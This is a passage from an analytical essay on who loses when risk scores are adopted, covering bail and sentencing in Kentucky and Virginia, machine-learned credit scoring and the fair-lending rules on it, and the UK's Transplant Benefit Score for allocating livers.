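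According to the 2024 version of Albright's paper, Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who served populations with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. Stevenson had also found that judges' responses varied from place to place. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed areas may have felt that the recommendation gave them less political protection.

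This violates neither the no-individual-loss rule nor a group-level guarantee, because Black defendants did better on average than before, and a judge who ignores a recommendation leaves the defendant at his baseline. But a policy has a problem if it treats two people with the same score alike on paper and then helps one more because of the county where police arrested him. Comparing outcomes with the baseline doesn't reveal this problem, so someone who cares about it needs a standard for how gains are shared as well as one for losses.

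### Why did judges respond to a recommendation with no new information?

Most judges already knew the risk levels before the law changed, and Albright estimates that they had been using them in about 80% of cases. If a score helps only by improving a judge's predictions, adding a recommendation based on the same score should have changed very little.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed what a mistake would cost the judge. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the error. When a judge jails someone who would have behaved well, nobody ever finds out. In a simplified form of Albright's model, the judge waives money bail when

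P(m) × c(m) < P(d) × c(d),

where P(m) is the chance that the released defendant misses court or is rearrested, c(m) is the blame the judge would then face, P(d) is the chance that money bail would keep the defendant in jail, and c(d) is the cost to the judge of that detention.

Suppose that money bail would keep half of defendants in jail, and that a judge considers a detention one-fifth as bad as being blamed for a bad release. She will then waive bail only for defendants whose risk is below 10%. If the legislature recommends release and she can halve the blame by saying that she followed the recommendation, the cut-off rises to 20%. She now waives bail for defendants between 10% and 20%, so all of them go home, even though she has no new information about their risk.

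To test the idea, Albright compares defendants just below and just above the 14-point line. In the 2024 version, those just below were 6.1 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail before the recommendation existed, and 13.7 points more likely afterward. The earlier gap arose because judges reacted to the label "high risk" and because more of the defendants above the line had felony convictions. Judges waived money bail for only 16% of those just above the line, so Albright at first put the relative effect of the 7.6-point increase at about 50%. The 2025 version puts it at 30–40%, after allowing for judges who had not used the risk levels before the law required it.

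Another test uses people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could see without a checklist that these people were low risk, yet waivers of money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for them too. This is good evidence that the recommendation influenced judges in some way besides informing them, but weaker evidence of how. Judges may have wanted protection from blame, deferred to the legislature, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason on the telephone, and any of these would produce the same pattern.

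If Albright is right, some people were in Kentucky's jails before 2011 because judges wanted to avoid blame. This makes the old decisions a weaker baseline. It also means that a simulation that only re-ranks defendants by risk can miss benefits as well as exaggerate them, because it leaves out judges' fear of criticism.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's courts began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s. The state wanted to divert a large share of the lowest-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies from jail or prison, and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Judges still made the final decision in both kinds of case. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied the effects in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*.

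Judges paid attention to the scores. Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for a recommendation of diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than otherwise similar offenders who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. However, judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing offenders who were eligible for scoring with others who were not, before and after scoring began. For nonviolent offenders, the net change in both imprisonment and sentence length was close to zero. People with low scores got shorter terms, which roughly offset the longer terms given to people with high scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

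This looks like the fixed-quota case, although nobody had fixed the number of prison places. Suppose judges used to imprison 500 of every 1,000 offenders for a year each, and after adopting the score they still imprison 500, but 60 of them are people who would previously have gone free. Sixty people then gain a year of freedom and 60 others lose one. If a year in prison is equally bad for everyone and reoffending does not change, these gains and losses cancel out, and the cost of the scoring leaves a net loss. The system then fails the no-individual-loss rule, because 60 people are worse off, and also fails the net-benefit test.

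Virginia may not have been quite this bad, since "no robust evidence" of a fall in reoffending does not rule out a small one. Stevenson and Doleac found that imprisonment reduced an offender's reoffending, on balance, for up to seven years after sentencing, and that the score did sort many offenders by risk. Moving prison time towards riskier people should therefore prevent some crime. But the effect could easily be tiny, because even their own best predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. It is fair to conclude that the losses were real, and that any gain was too small or uncertain to be shown to exceed them.

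#### Young offenders

Young offenders fared worst under the change. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of crime, so a young offender tends to score high even with a short record. After judges began receiving the scores, young offenders' chance of imprisonment rose by 4 percentage points and their sentences grew by 12%, both relative to older offenders. If judges had followed the scores in every case, the increases would have been 15 points and 53%.

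Judges held back because they have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, on the view that a 19-year-old is less to blame for a crime than a 40-year-old who does the same thing. This gives young offenders a better claim to their baseline than most of the losers discussed so far. A New York defendant who would have drawn a lenient judge was merely lucky, whereas Virginia courts were lenient to young offenders on a principle unrelated to risk. Under theScore-based system, youth raised the risk score and so counted toward a longer term. Supporters of the score could reply that public safety matters more than blame at sentencing. That is a respectable view about the purpose of punishment, but a more accurate score would not show that it is right.

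The effect on racial gaps was less clear. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the gaps grew statewide, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants relative to white ones. The gaps grew in the courts where judges responded most to the score. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient to high-scoring white defendants than to Black defendants with the same score.

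#### Sex offenders

A high sex-offender risk score raised the upper end of the recommended sentence, while a low score didn't change it. Offenders just above the cut-off got sentences about 34% longer than those just below it. But imprisonment and sentence length for sex offenders fell overall, because judges became more lenient towards low scorers, which more than offset the increases for high scorers.

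Stevenson and Doleac offer an explanation much like Albright's, though they don't claim to have proved it. A low score may protect a judge who wants to be lenient from the political consequences if the offender commits another crime. Whatever the reason, knowing which way a rule allows scores to push sentences is little help in predicting which way sentences will move. A one-way recommendation can't guarantee that nobody will be made worse off if judges are free to respond to it as they like.

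### Would the scores have worked if judges had followed them?

A defender of risk scores can accept all of this and blame the judges. If judges override the algorithm for bad reasons, the disappointing results are evidence against the overrides and for more automation.

The best evidence for this reply comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023). They studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges often overrode a bail algorithm, both to release defendants and to detain them. They compared each judge with the algorithm when it released the same share of defendants as that judge. Like Kleinberg and colleagues in New York, they relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges, but they extrapolated from the records of more lenient judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

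About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random which recommendations to override. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it did not have. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and a defendant's finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

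The New York defendant's sister promised to bring him to court. A hearing lets a judge consider that promise, which is useful if the judge is good at telling which promises matter. With most judges in this city, the hearing seems to have made the decision less accurate. The defendant might still want it, because an inaccurate decision can be lenient.

Stevenson and Doleac think that researchers have overestimated judges' errors, because a judge who spares a risky 19-year-old may be competently pursuing a different goal. They expect the same reluctance to jail young people to appear in bail decisions. Angelova and colleagues partly answer this. Bail law in their city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and they found similar results across defendants' ages, races and charge levels, so youth alone probably doesn't explain the poor overrides there. The objection is much stronger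 for sentencing, as in Virginia, where judges may legitimately consider blame. Calling every departure from the score a mistake there assumes that only risk should matter, which is the point in dispute.

Risk scores do not always outperform judges. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a points-based score built from nine risk factors. A judge received the score only in randomly chosen cases, so other changes during the trial could not explain a difference in results. The score made little difference overall to the judge's decisions or to how defendants behaved. A later analysis found that it did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail, and that replacing the judge with the score would have made them less accurate. One county's results cannot overturn the mid-Atlantic result, but they show that a court can't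 assume its own judges are less accurate than a risk score.

#### Automatic release

Kentucky later removed the override for some defendants. Between 2013 and 2017 it phased in a programme that automatically released people, with no judge involved, who had low risk scores and were charged with certain nonviolent, non-sexual misdemeanours. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, compared eligible defendants with ineligible ones in the same counties. Time in detention fell by about 42%, a far larger effect than the 2011 recommendations had on release. The rate of missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, too small a change to distinguish from chance.

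So the reply is right that a binding rule can achieve what a recommendation does not. The programme spared defendants 26 days in jail for each additional missed appearance. It cut detention by about 223,000 hours a year, which implies about 360 extra missed appearances a year. It also seems to have saved the pretrial system money. The programme probably passes the net-benefit test, unless one thinks that a missed appearance in a shoplifting case is worse than 26 days in jail.

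The programme also comes close to satisfying the no-individual-loss rule for defendants, since release without conditions is the most lenient decision available. But some defendants may be worse off if the rule counts the consequences of a decision. Among people who would otherwise have faced money bail, 12% of those who would have come to court now missed it, and a missed date can lead to a warrant or a fine. Someone who would have spent one night in jail and then come to court may be worse off after automatic release, much like the borrower who gets a loan and defaults. For members of the public, the rule fails if even one of the extra rearrests is genuine. Albright's estimates for people spared money bail suggest that some are, with about one new rearrest for every ten people who avoid a longer stay in jail.

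None of this shows that removing overrides would have made the other systems succeed without leaving anyone worse off. Kentucky's programme automated only lenient decisions, and it accepted more missed court dates in return. A defender of Virginia's system would need judges to follow the score whether it favoured leniency or severity, which would again make some people worse off. Full compliance in Virginia would have almost quadrupled the relative increase in imprisonment for young defendants. The overrides reduced the total gain but also protected some people from harm, so a court that removes them has to justify the losses they prevented.

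### How much should a forecast count?

Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that the potential gain in simulations like New York's is often real. But the net-benefit test applies to the system a court actually adopts, so the forecast also depends on the share of the potential gain that remains once judges decide how to use the scores. That share was about a ninth in Kentucky in 2011 (4 points out of 37) and too small to detect for nonviolent offenders in Virginia.

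Ludwig and colleagues' budget estimate for New York assumed that judges would achieve a quarter of the simulated reduction in jailing, or 1,000 fewer detentions a year. At Kentucky's share, there would be about 430 fewer, and the city would save around 15 million dollars, well above the 4 million that the algorithm costs to build and deploy. At Virginia's share, the city would spend the 4 million and save nothing, and some defendants would go to jail in place of others. The comparison is crude, since the scores, the decisions and the judges all differ, but it suggests that the algorithm would still be worth adopting if judges responded as they did in Kentucky, though not if they responded as they did in Virginia.

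A court can test which of these it will get by giving the score to judges in a random half of cases for a year, as Dane County did, and comparing detentions, missed court dates and new arrests in the two halves. It should also record each judge's provisional decision before revealing the score, because the detention totals for the two halves would not show how many people judges jailed because of the score.

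## Credit: machine-learned scores and automated lending

Actual compensation should be easier to arrange in lending than in bail or sentencing, because most losses from a new credit score are sums of money. A lender can refund an overcharge, while a court cannot give back a night in jail. The baseline is often different too, since American lenders have used statistical scores for decades and a new score may replace an older one rather than a loan officer.

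### Why a better score produces losers

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020), in *Predictably Unequal*, model a competitive lender, which charges each borrower the lowest interest rate at which it breaks even. In a simplified version of their model, that rate R solves

(1 − P)(1 + R) + P × s = 1 + ρ,

where P is the borrower's chance of default, s is the share of the loan the lender recovers after a default, and ρ is the lender's own cost of funds. If funds cost 4% and the lender recovers 60%, a borrower with a 2% chance of default pays 4.9%, and one with a 6% chance pays 6.8%. But a higher rate means larger payments, which make default more likely. For some borrowers, no rate lets the lender break even, so it refuses them. The same estimate of risk therefore affects both who gets a loan and what each borrower pays.

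Suppose an older model gives each of 100 borrowers a 4% chance of default, and a more flexible one estimates 2% for half of them and 6% for the other half. The average is still 4%, but 50 people now look riskier. Fuster and colleagues prove more generally that the best predictions from the more flexible method are more spread out than the old ones but have the same average. Unless the new method changes nothing, somebody's estimated risk must rise. A no-individual-loss rule applied to these estimates would therefore forbid every improvement in a score, much as it forbids any reallocation of a fixed number of places.

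Most borrowers can still gain when the average estimated risk stays the same. If estimated risk falls for 65 of 100 borrowers, it rises for the other 35 by nearly twice as much on average.

*The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) examines a car-finance company that adopted automated credit scoring. The change appears to have raised the company's profits by roughly 1,000 dollars per loan. Screening out high-risk borrowers and offering more generous loans to lower-risk ones contributed about equally to the increase.

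### Mortgage borrowers under two models

Fuster and colleagues tested their theory on 9.4 million US mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. They used facts such as income, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within three years. They compared a logit, a standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes, with a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can capture, for example, that a low income matters more when the credit score is also low. Neither model used race. On loans held back for testing, the random forest's R², the share of the variation in default that a model explains, was about 14% higher than the logit's. The improvement was modest, because both models explained only around 3% of that variation.

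In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers report that the random forest lowered the estimated risk of about 65% of white non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers, but only about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. One possible explanation is that the random forest used other borrower data as a proxy for race. To check, the researchers added race to the logit and measured how much its predictions improved. Adding race produced less than 10% of the total improvement from adding race and then switching to the random forest. Most of the improvement came from the random forest's flexibility, so removing proxies for race would probably still leave most of the losers worse off.

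The researchers then used the break-even model to estimate approvals and interest rates. The rates below are in percentage points above or below the market average.

| Borrowers | Approved, logit | Approved, random forest | Average rate, logit | Average rate, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
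| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | +0.022 | +0.060 |

The random forest meets a group-level guarantee on approvals, which rise in every group and most for Black borrowers. It fails one on interest rates, because average rates rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. The increase for Black borrowers, 0.038 percentage points, is about $76 a year on a $200,000 mortgage. Part of it comes from approving more people at high rates. Newly approved Black and Hispanic borrowers would pay about one percentage point above the market average, which is expensive but may be better than no mortgage.

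The higher approval rates are also net figures, because some borrowers whom the logit would have approved lose access to credit. These borrowers had been paying about 0.7 points above the average. Their individual losses are probably the largest and the hardest to value, because a family that cannot get a mortgage may not be able to buy the home.

The lenders are simulated, and the data cover only people who obtained mortgages. The figures therefore leave out people real lenders turned away, some of whom might have gained the most from a better score.

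### Newer mortgage scores

The mortgage market is now changing the credit scores it uses. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, have relied on a score called FICO Classic since the late 1990s. According to Milliman's *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics for FICO Score* (2026), their regulator had approved two more by May 2026, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T. Both consider a borrower's behavior over 24 months rather than at a single moment.

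Interested parties have supplied much of the evidence on these scores. FICO commissioned Milliman's comparison. VantageScore (2026), which the three main American credit bureaus own, publicised a study by the research firm Prosperity Now. The study found that VantageScore 4.0 ranks mortgage borrowers by risk better than FICO does. VantageScore also claims, in National Mortgage Professional's *VantageScore Says 4.0 Model Could Unlock $1 Trillion In Mortgage Originations* (2026), that its model can score five million more creditworthy borrowers than FICO 10T can.

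Most of those five million people stand to gain, since they have no FICO 10T score to lose. But among people with both scores, a more accurate ranking moves some down and others up. Neither ranking accuracy nor the number of people scored measures how many borrowers would pay more. A lender could find out by pricing the same files under the old and new scores and counting how many borrowers would pay more and how many would pay less. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released historical loan data in mid-2026 to help lenders compare the scores, which should make some of this work easier.

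### A randomised trial in car lending

The evidence is better on what happens when a machine replaces human underwriters, the employees who decide whether to lend and on what terms. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studies one of the ten largest US car lenders, which introduced an automated system in 2013. The lender randomly sent half of its applications to the machine and half to its underwriters. About two million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans.

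Human underwriters followed guidelines that used facts about borrowers to sort them into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. The machine put the same kinds of facts into a fairly simple equation, which the lender had derived from a regression on past defaults.

Jansen and colleagues found that the machine's loans earned a profit of about 29% of the money invested, compared with 26.4% for the underwriters' loans, a relative increase of 10.2%. The machine's borrowers were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default but paid interest rates 0.44 points higher, in a sample where the average rate was nearly 19%. After adjusting for the characteristics of the loan, car and borrower, the machine's rates were still 0.29 points higher and its default rate 2.1 points lower.

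On a 10,000-dollar loan over five years, 0.29 points comes to about 95 dollars in extra payments. The adjusted gain in profit was 2.4 points, or about 240 dollars on the same loan. The lender could have refunded the 95 dollars and kept about 145, so the change passes the hypothetical compensation test for people who received loans. Some borrowers also avoided a default, which can mean losing the car and having a damaged credit record. If 100 borrowers each pay 95 dollars more and two fewer of them default, borrowers as a group gain if a default costs the borrower more than 4,750 dollars. But most of those who pay the 95 dollars would never have defaulted, so this is another case in which the group can gain while many of its members lose.

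These sums leave out applicants whom the machine refused. Indarte (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, a published set of comments on the trial, notes that ideal data would include the characteristics of rejected applicants. The machine made about 49% of the loans in the part of the sample with data on the dealer's area, which suggests that it funded roughly 5% fewer loans than the underwriters. That small net difference could still hide many people whom the machine refused but an underwriter would have accepted, offset by almost as many whom the machine accepted but an underwriter would have refused.

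#### Which borrowers were affected?

The difference in profit was largest for risky borrowers. Jansen and colleagues report a gap of 5.3 percentage points for people with low credit scores and high debts relative to income, about twice the gap for those with high scores and low debts. The gap did not vary measurably with the shares of Black, Asian or Hispanic workers in the dealership's area. This is weak evidence about race, because the comparison uses the racial makeup of an area instead of each borrower's race, and it covers profits but not refusals.

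Some of the borrowers left worse off had benefited from their underwriters' incentives. According to Indarte, the lender paid underwriters an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay tied to loan performance. Loans worth more than 125% of the car's value required a higher interest rate, which made the lender's offer less attractive to the dealer. Underwriters made unusually many loans to risky borrowers just below that line, and at lower rates than the machine offered. After three years, the default rate on loans just below the line was 8 percentage points lower for the machine's loans than for the underwriters'.

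A borrower who loses one of these bargains pays more, but it is hard to see why she was entitled to the lower price. The underwriter offered it partly to earn a commission at the employer's expense, and it may not even have helped her if she was likely to default on the loan. A borrower has a better complaint if she loses a fair rate because the equation doesn't account for her unusual circumstances. The trial reports only averages, so we can't tell from it how many borrowers were in each position.

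### What compensation would do to prices

Suppose 100 people borrow £1,000 each. The lender cannot tell them apart, so it charges everyone 8%, or £80, to cover expected losses. It loses an average of 4% on loans to half of the borrowers and 12% on loans to the other half. A score that measured risk perfectly would let competing lenders charge £40 to the first half and £120 to the second. Fifty people would gain £40 each and 50 would lose £40 each, so borrowers would pay the same total and the score would fail the net-benefit test.

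Now suppose automation also saves £5 per loan, and competition leads lenders to pass this saving on to borrowers. The 50 low-risk borrowers gain £45 each, or £2,250 in total, and the 50 high-risk borrowers lose £35 each, or £1,750 in total. The change now passes the net-benefit test by £500, and the low-risk borrowers could fully compensate the high-risk borrowers by giving up £35 each.

| Arrangement | Low-risk borrower pays | High-risk borrower pays |
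|---|---|---|
| One price for everyone | £80 | £80 |
| Score and automation | £35 | £115 |
| Score and automation, losers repaid | £70 | £80 |
| Automation with one price | £75 | £75 |

Repaying the losers shrinks the price gap from £80 to £10, and the remaining £10 comes from the automation saving. If the gainers shared that saving equally, everyone would pay £75 and the gap would be zero. Actual compensation therefore undoes the score's effect on prices. The lender could have reached the same result by automating the paperwork and leaving the score out. In this example, the no-loss rule does not reduce efficiency, because the score only moves money from some borrowers to others.

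A score creates value of its own when the resulting prices change who borrows. Suppose another 20 low-risk people would pay up to £60 to borrow. They don't borrow at £80, but at £35 they do and gain £25 each, or £500 in total. If the lender then adds the £35 levy to every low-risk loan, the charge rises to £70 and these 20 people stop borrowing. A lender could charge the levy only to its existing low-risk customers, but a rival would soon win them over by offering £35. Compensating the losers therefore requires a tax or rule that binds all lenders and doesn't drive away the new borrowers.

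A one-way rule, which lets the score lower a price but never raise it, has the same problem. The original 100 borrowers pay £5,750 in total, while their loans cost £7,500, so someone has to cover the missing £1,750. The same would happen in the mortgage market if borrowers could always use whichever approved score made them look safer. No borrower would lose at first, but lenders would eventually raise prices to cover the shortfall.

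#### Did the losers have a claim to the old price?

Low-risk borrowers can reply that they should never have been paying £80, because £40 of it covered other people's defaults, and that the score ends a subsidy nobody agreed to.

But it ends only part of the subsidy. If the lender loses 60% of a loan when someone defaults, an expected loss of 12% means about 10 of the 50 high-risk borrowers will default and 40 will repay in full. Those 40 now pay £35 more to cover the defaults of the other 10. Reliable borrowers pay for unreliable ones under any score that can't predict individual defaults, and a finer score changes which reliable people pay. This weakens the argument that the new price is what each borrower deserves, although it doesn't give anyone a right to the old price.

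A new score does not change the terms of existing fixed-rate loans, so those borrowers have something close to a guarantee that it won't make them worse off. The people who lose are mostly future applicants, many of whom will never know what terms they would have been offered under the old score.

### Is possible compensation enough?

Kaldor and Hicks would have approved the score with automation even if nobody paid the £1,750. Kaldor was replying to the economist Roy Harrod. According to the encyclopedia entry *Welfare Economics*, Harrod argued in 1938 that repealing the Corn Laws brought the community a net gain only if one treated everyone affected as equal in some sense. Lionel Robbins had argued that economists had no scientific basis for comparing people in this way. Kaldor thought his test avoided such comparisons because it separated the question of whether a reform could leave everyone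 better off from the question of whether the government should compensate the losers.

This separation has some appeal in lending. High-risk borrowers are not all poor, so keeping loan prices equal is a clumsy way to help poor people. A government could let lenders price risk accurately and use taxes and benefits to help people on low incomes, whether they borrow or not. The argument is much weaker if the government clearly won't provide that help.

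#### Scitovsky's reversal

In *A Note on Welfare Propositions in Economics* (1941), Tibor Scitovsky found a logical problem with the test, which is that a change and its reversal can both pass. Suppose a credit union serves two families, the Parks and the Reeds. If loan officers decide, the Parks get two car loans and the Reeds get one home-repair loan. If an algorithm decides, the Parks get one car loan and the Reeds get two home-repair loans. Each family would rather have one loan of each kind than two of the same kind.

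Adopting the algorithm passes the test, and so does going back to the credit union's officers. If the credit union adopts the algorithm, the Reeds could give their extra repair loan to the Parks. The Parks would then have one of each, which they prefer to two car loans, and the Reeds would be no worse off than before. If the credit union then goes back to its officers, the Parks could give their regained car loan to the Reeds. The Reeds would then have one of each, which they prefer to two repair loans, and the Parks would be no worse off than under the algorithm.

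Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes the test and the reverse change fails. HET Website's *The Paretian System* calls this requirement the double criteria. The score with automation meets it easily, because going back to the single price would lose £500. Reversals happen only if the mix of goods people have changes and their preferences depend on what else they hold. Neither condition matters much when a loan costs £35 more, so Scitovsky's objection only slightly weakens the case for using hypothetical compensation to judge small price changes.

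#### Little's objection

Ian Little's objection in *A Critique of Welfare Economics* (1950) is more serious here. He argued that a change should be judged by whether it makes the distribution of wealth better or worse, and not only by whether the winners could compensate the losers. In the loan example, the £500 net gain assumes that a pound matters equally to everyone. If it matters 1.3 times as much to high-risk borrowers, their losses outweigh the gains. A weight of 1.3 doesn't seem too high, since low income can make a borrower look risky.

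Supporters of hypothetical compensation can accept this and still object to judging reforms one at a time. Hicks argued in *The Rehabilitation of Consumers' Surplus* (1941) that if a society consistently adopts reforms whose gains exceed their losses, almost everyone will probably be better off eventually, because people who lose from one reform will gain from others. Compensating the losers each time would then be an expensive way to reach much the same result.

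### Do the same people keep losing?

Hicks's reply depends on different people losing from different reforms. Suppose each reform gives a person a £45 gain or a £35 loss with equal probability. After one reform, half the population is worse off. After ten independent reforms, about 38% are worse off, and after 100 only about 10%. But if the same half loses every time, each of them is £3,500 worse off after 100 reforms, while the average person is £500 better off.

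In lending, the losses are unlikely to be independent, because lenders look at similar facts. A low income or an old bankruptcy can count against a person at every lender. Until recently, mortgages sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also depended on a single type of score.

Sharing a model can greatly increase the number of people whom every lender refuses. Suppose an applicant tries five lenders, each of which refuses 20% of applicants. If the lenders decided independently, all five would refuse only about 3 people in 10,000. If they used the same model and cut-off, all five would refuse 2,000 in 10,000, although each lender's refusal rate would be unchanged. Disagreement among human underwriters is unfair in some ways, but it gives someone misjudged by one lender another chance.

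Those second chances still existed in the market where the car-loan trial took place. Dealers typically had offers from competing lenders, so an applicant whom the machine refused could often borrow elsewhere. Indarte asks whether widespread adoption would make lenders' prices converge. At the one lender in the trial, the machine's rates followed the recorded facts about borrowers and loans slightly more closely than the underwriters' rates did. This is consistent with automation removing some idiosyncratic variation, but results from one lender don't establish how a whole market would behave.

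Evidence from outside lending suggests that using different models does not fully solve the problem. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems that classify images, speech and text. It found that every available system got some people wrong, and that improving individual systems rarely reduced the number of such people. Loan applications are different enough that the rate of repeated error could be much higher or lower. To measure it, a regulator would need to link each person's applications across lenders and compare the number of applicants refused everywhere they applied with the number expected by chance.

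Shared models can also repeat gains across lenders. If an old score wrongly marked someone as risky, that person may get better offers everywhere once lenders replace it. And if lenders use several approved mortgage scores that sometimes disagree, borrowers could regain some of the second chances that a single score removed. So the claim that losses even out may be true for many borrowers, but it is least convincing for those who most need it to be true, people with several characteristics that every model treats as risky.

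### What American lending law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. Its main regulation, Regulation B, long recognised discrimination by effect as well as by intention. The consumer-law group NCLC traces this "effects test" to 1977. In broad terms, a lender whose neutral policy harmed a protected group more than others had to show a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way.

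On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that removes the effects test from Regulation B. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says the rule takes effect on 21 July 2026 and notes that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the Act. The change follows an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to stop using such tests. Intentional discrimination remains illegal. KPMG (2026) notes that the rule leaves the Fair Housing Act and state laws unchanged. Mortgage lenders therefore still face rules that do not apply to car loans. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with their own strict standards.

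The old effects test compared groups with one another under the same policy, so even it was not a group-level guarantee in the sense used here, which compares each group with its own baseline. In Fuster and colleagues' simulation, the gap between the average rates of Black and white non-Hispanic borrowers widens from about 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points. A regulator might have questioned the random forest because of that, and the lender could have replied that its predictions were better. But a lender that raised every group's rates by the same amount would have made everyone worse off without changing the gap.

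The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant who is refused credit to the specific reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. The reasons can help her correct a mistake in her file or decide what to change before applying again. The right to reasons doesn't guarantee her the decision she would have received under an earlier loan officer or score, and the lender doesn't have to work out what that decision would have been.

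The 2026 rule also affects one possible way of actually compensating people who lose from a new score. Special purpose credit programmes let lenders offer favourable terms to people who would otherwise struggle to get credit, including members of disadvantaged groups. A lender could use such a programme to return some of the gain from a new score to the groups that lost most. According to Greenberg Traurig, the rule places new conditions and limits on these programmes, so compensating people as members of a group is now legally harder. A lender can still compensate them as individuals, for instance by capping the increase in anyone's price, but it will have to fund the compensation and keep the customers who pay for it.

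## Liver transplants in the United Kingdom: a score that moved organs between age groups

Unlike a borrower who loses from a new credit score, a patient who dies waiting for a liver cannot be compensated. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation in the UK, began using a statistical score to decide who gets the first offer of many donated livers. Fewer people died on the waiting list over the next two years, but a larger share of livers went to older patients instead of younger ones. A review has since recommended changing the score again, which would probably shift some livers back to younger patients.

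Livers are so scarce that allocating them is close to dividing a fixed quota. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that in one year, 815 patients were already waiting, 1,148 joined the list and 884 received a transplant.

### From local zones to a national ranking

Under the old arrangement, each donor hospital belonged to the zone of one transplant centre, which had first claim on any liver donated there. The centre's doctors chose a patient by blood group, size and need. Most centres judged need by UKELD, a score that uses blood tests to estimate how likely a patient is to die while waiting. A patient's chances therefore depended partly on where donors died and on who else was waiting at her centre.

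NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a presentation for hospital staff, explains the replacement. When a liver becomes available from a donor who has died by brain-death criteria, a computer ranks suitable patients across the country, and staff offer the liver to the person at the top. If her surgeon declines it, they offer it to the next person. The ranking uses the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS):

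TBS = ∫₀⁵ S_T(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S_W(t) dt.

S_T(t) is the estimated chance that the patient is alive t years after receiving this liver. S_W(t) is the estimated chance that she is alive and still well enough to stay on the list after t years without a transplant. Each integral is an expected number of days within the next five years, so neither can exceed 1,826. A patient who can expect 1,500 days with the liver and 600 without it scores 900.

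The estimates use 21 facts about the patient, including age, sex, the cause of the liver disease, blood test results, kidney support, and the number and size of any tumours. They also use seven facts about the donor, including age, cause of death, diabetes and body mass index. Statisticians fitted the original models to data from patients who joined the list or had a transplant between 2006 and 2012.

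The score doesn't allocate every liver. Patients who will die within days without a transplant come first, and separate rules apply to children. Livers from donors declared dead after their heart stops still go to the local centre, whose doctors choose the recipient. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, patients ranked by the score received 2,389 of the 6,623 livers transplanted in the scheme's first seven and a half years, or about 36%.

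#### How the designers chose the score

The designers aimed for the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). They simulated what would have happened in 2013, with 1,287 registrations and 629 donors, if each of three national rules had replaced the centres' decisions.

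| Who gets the liver | Deaths, or removals because of deterioration | Expected patient-years |
|---|---|---|
| Centres' actual choices | 93 | 4,581 |
| Patient likely to die soonest without it | 48 | 5,187 |
| Patient likely to live longest after it | 95 | 4,779 |
| Patient with the largest predicted benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

The benefit rule did only slightly better than ranking patients by need alone. Both avoided the same number of deaths, and ranking by need produced 606 extra patient-years, 89% of the benefit rule's 681. The rule that favoured the longest survival after a transplant did badly because sicker patients died while they waited. The table doesn't show what the score did in practice, because all of the patient-years are predictions from survival models.

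### Why a five-year limit can favour older patients

In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations argue that the five-year limit underestimates the benefit of a transplant for younger people. They say the designers used it because they lacked longer-term data.

Suppose a 64-year-old and a 35-year-old are equally ill according to their blood tests. Without a transplant, the older patient would live 0.7 years and the younger one 2.4 years. With a transplant, they would live 10 and 25 years, a gain of 9.3 years for the older patient and 22.6 for the younger. But the score counts only the first five years, which both would survive with a transplant. The benefit it measures is therefore 4.3 years for the older patient (5 minus 0.7) and 2.6 for the younger (5 minus 2.4), so the older patient ranks higher.

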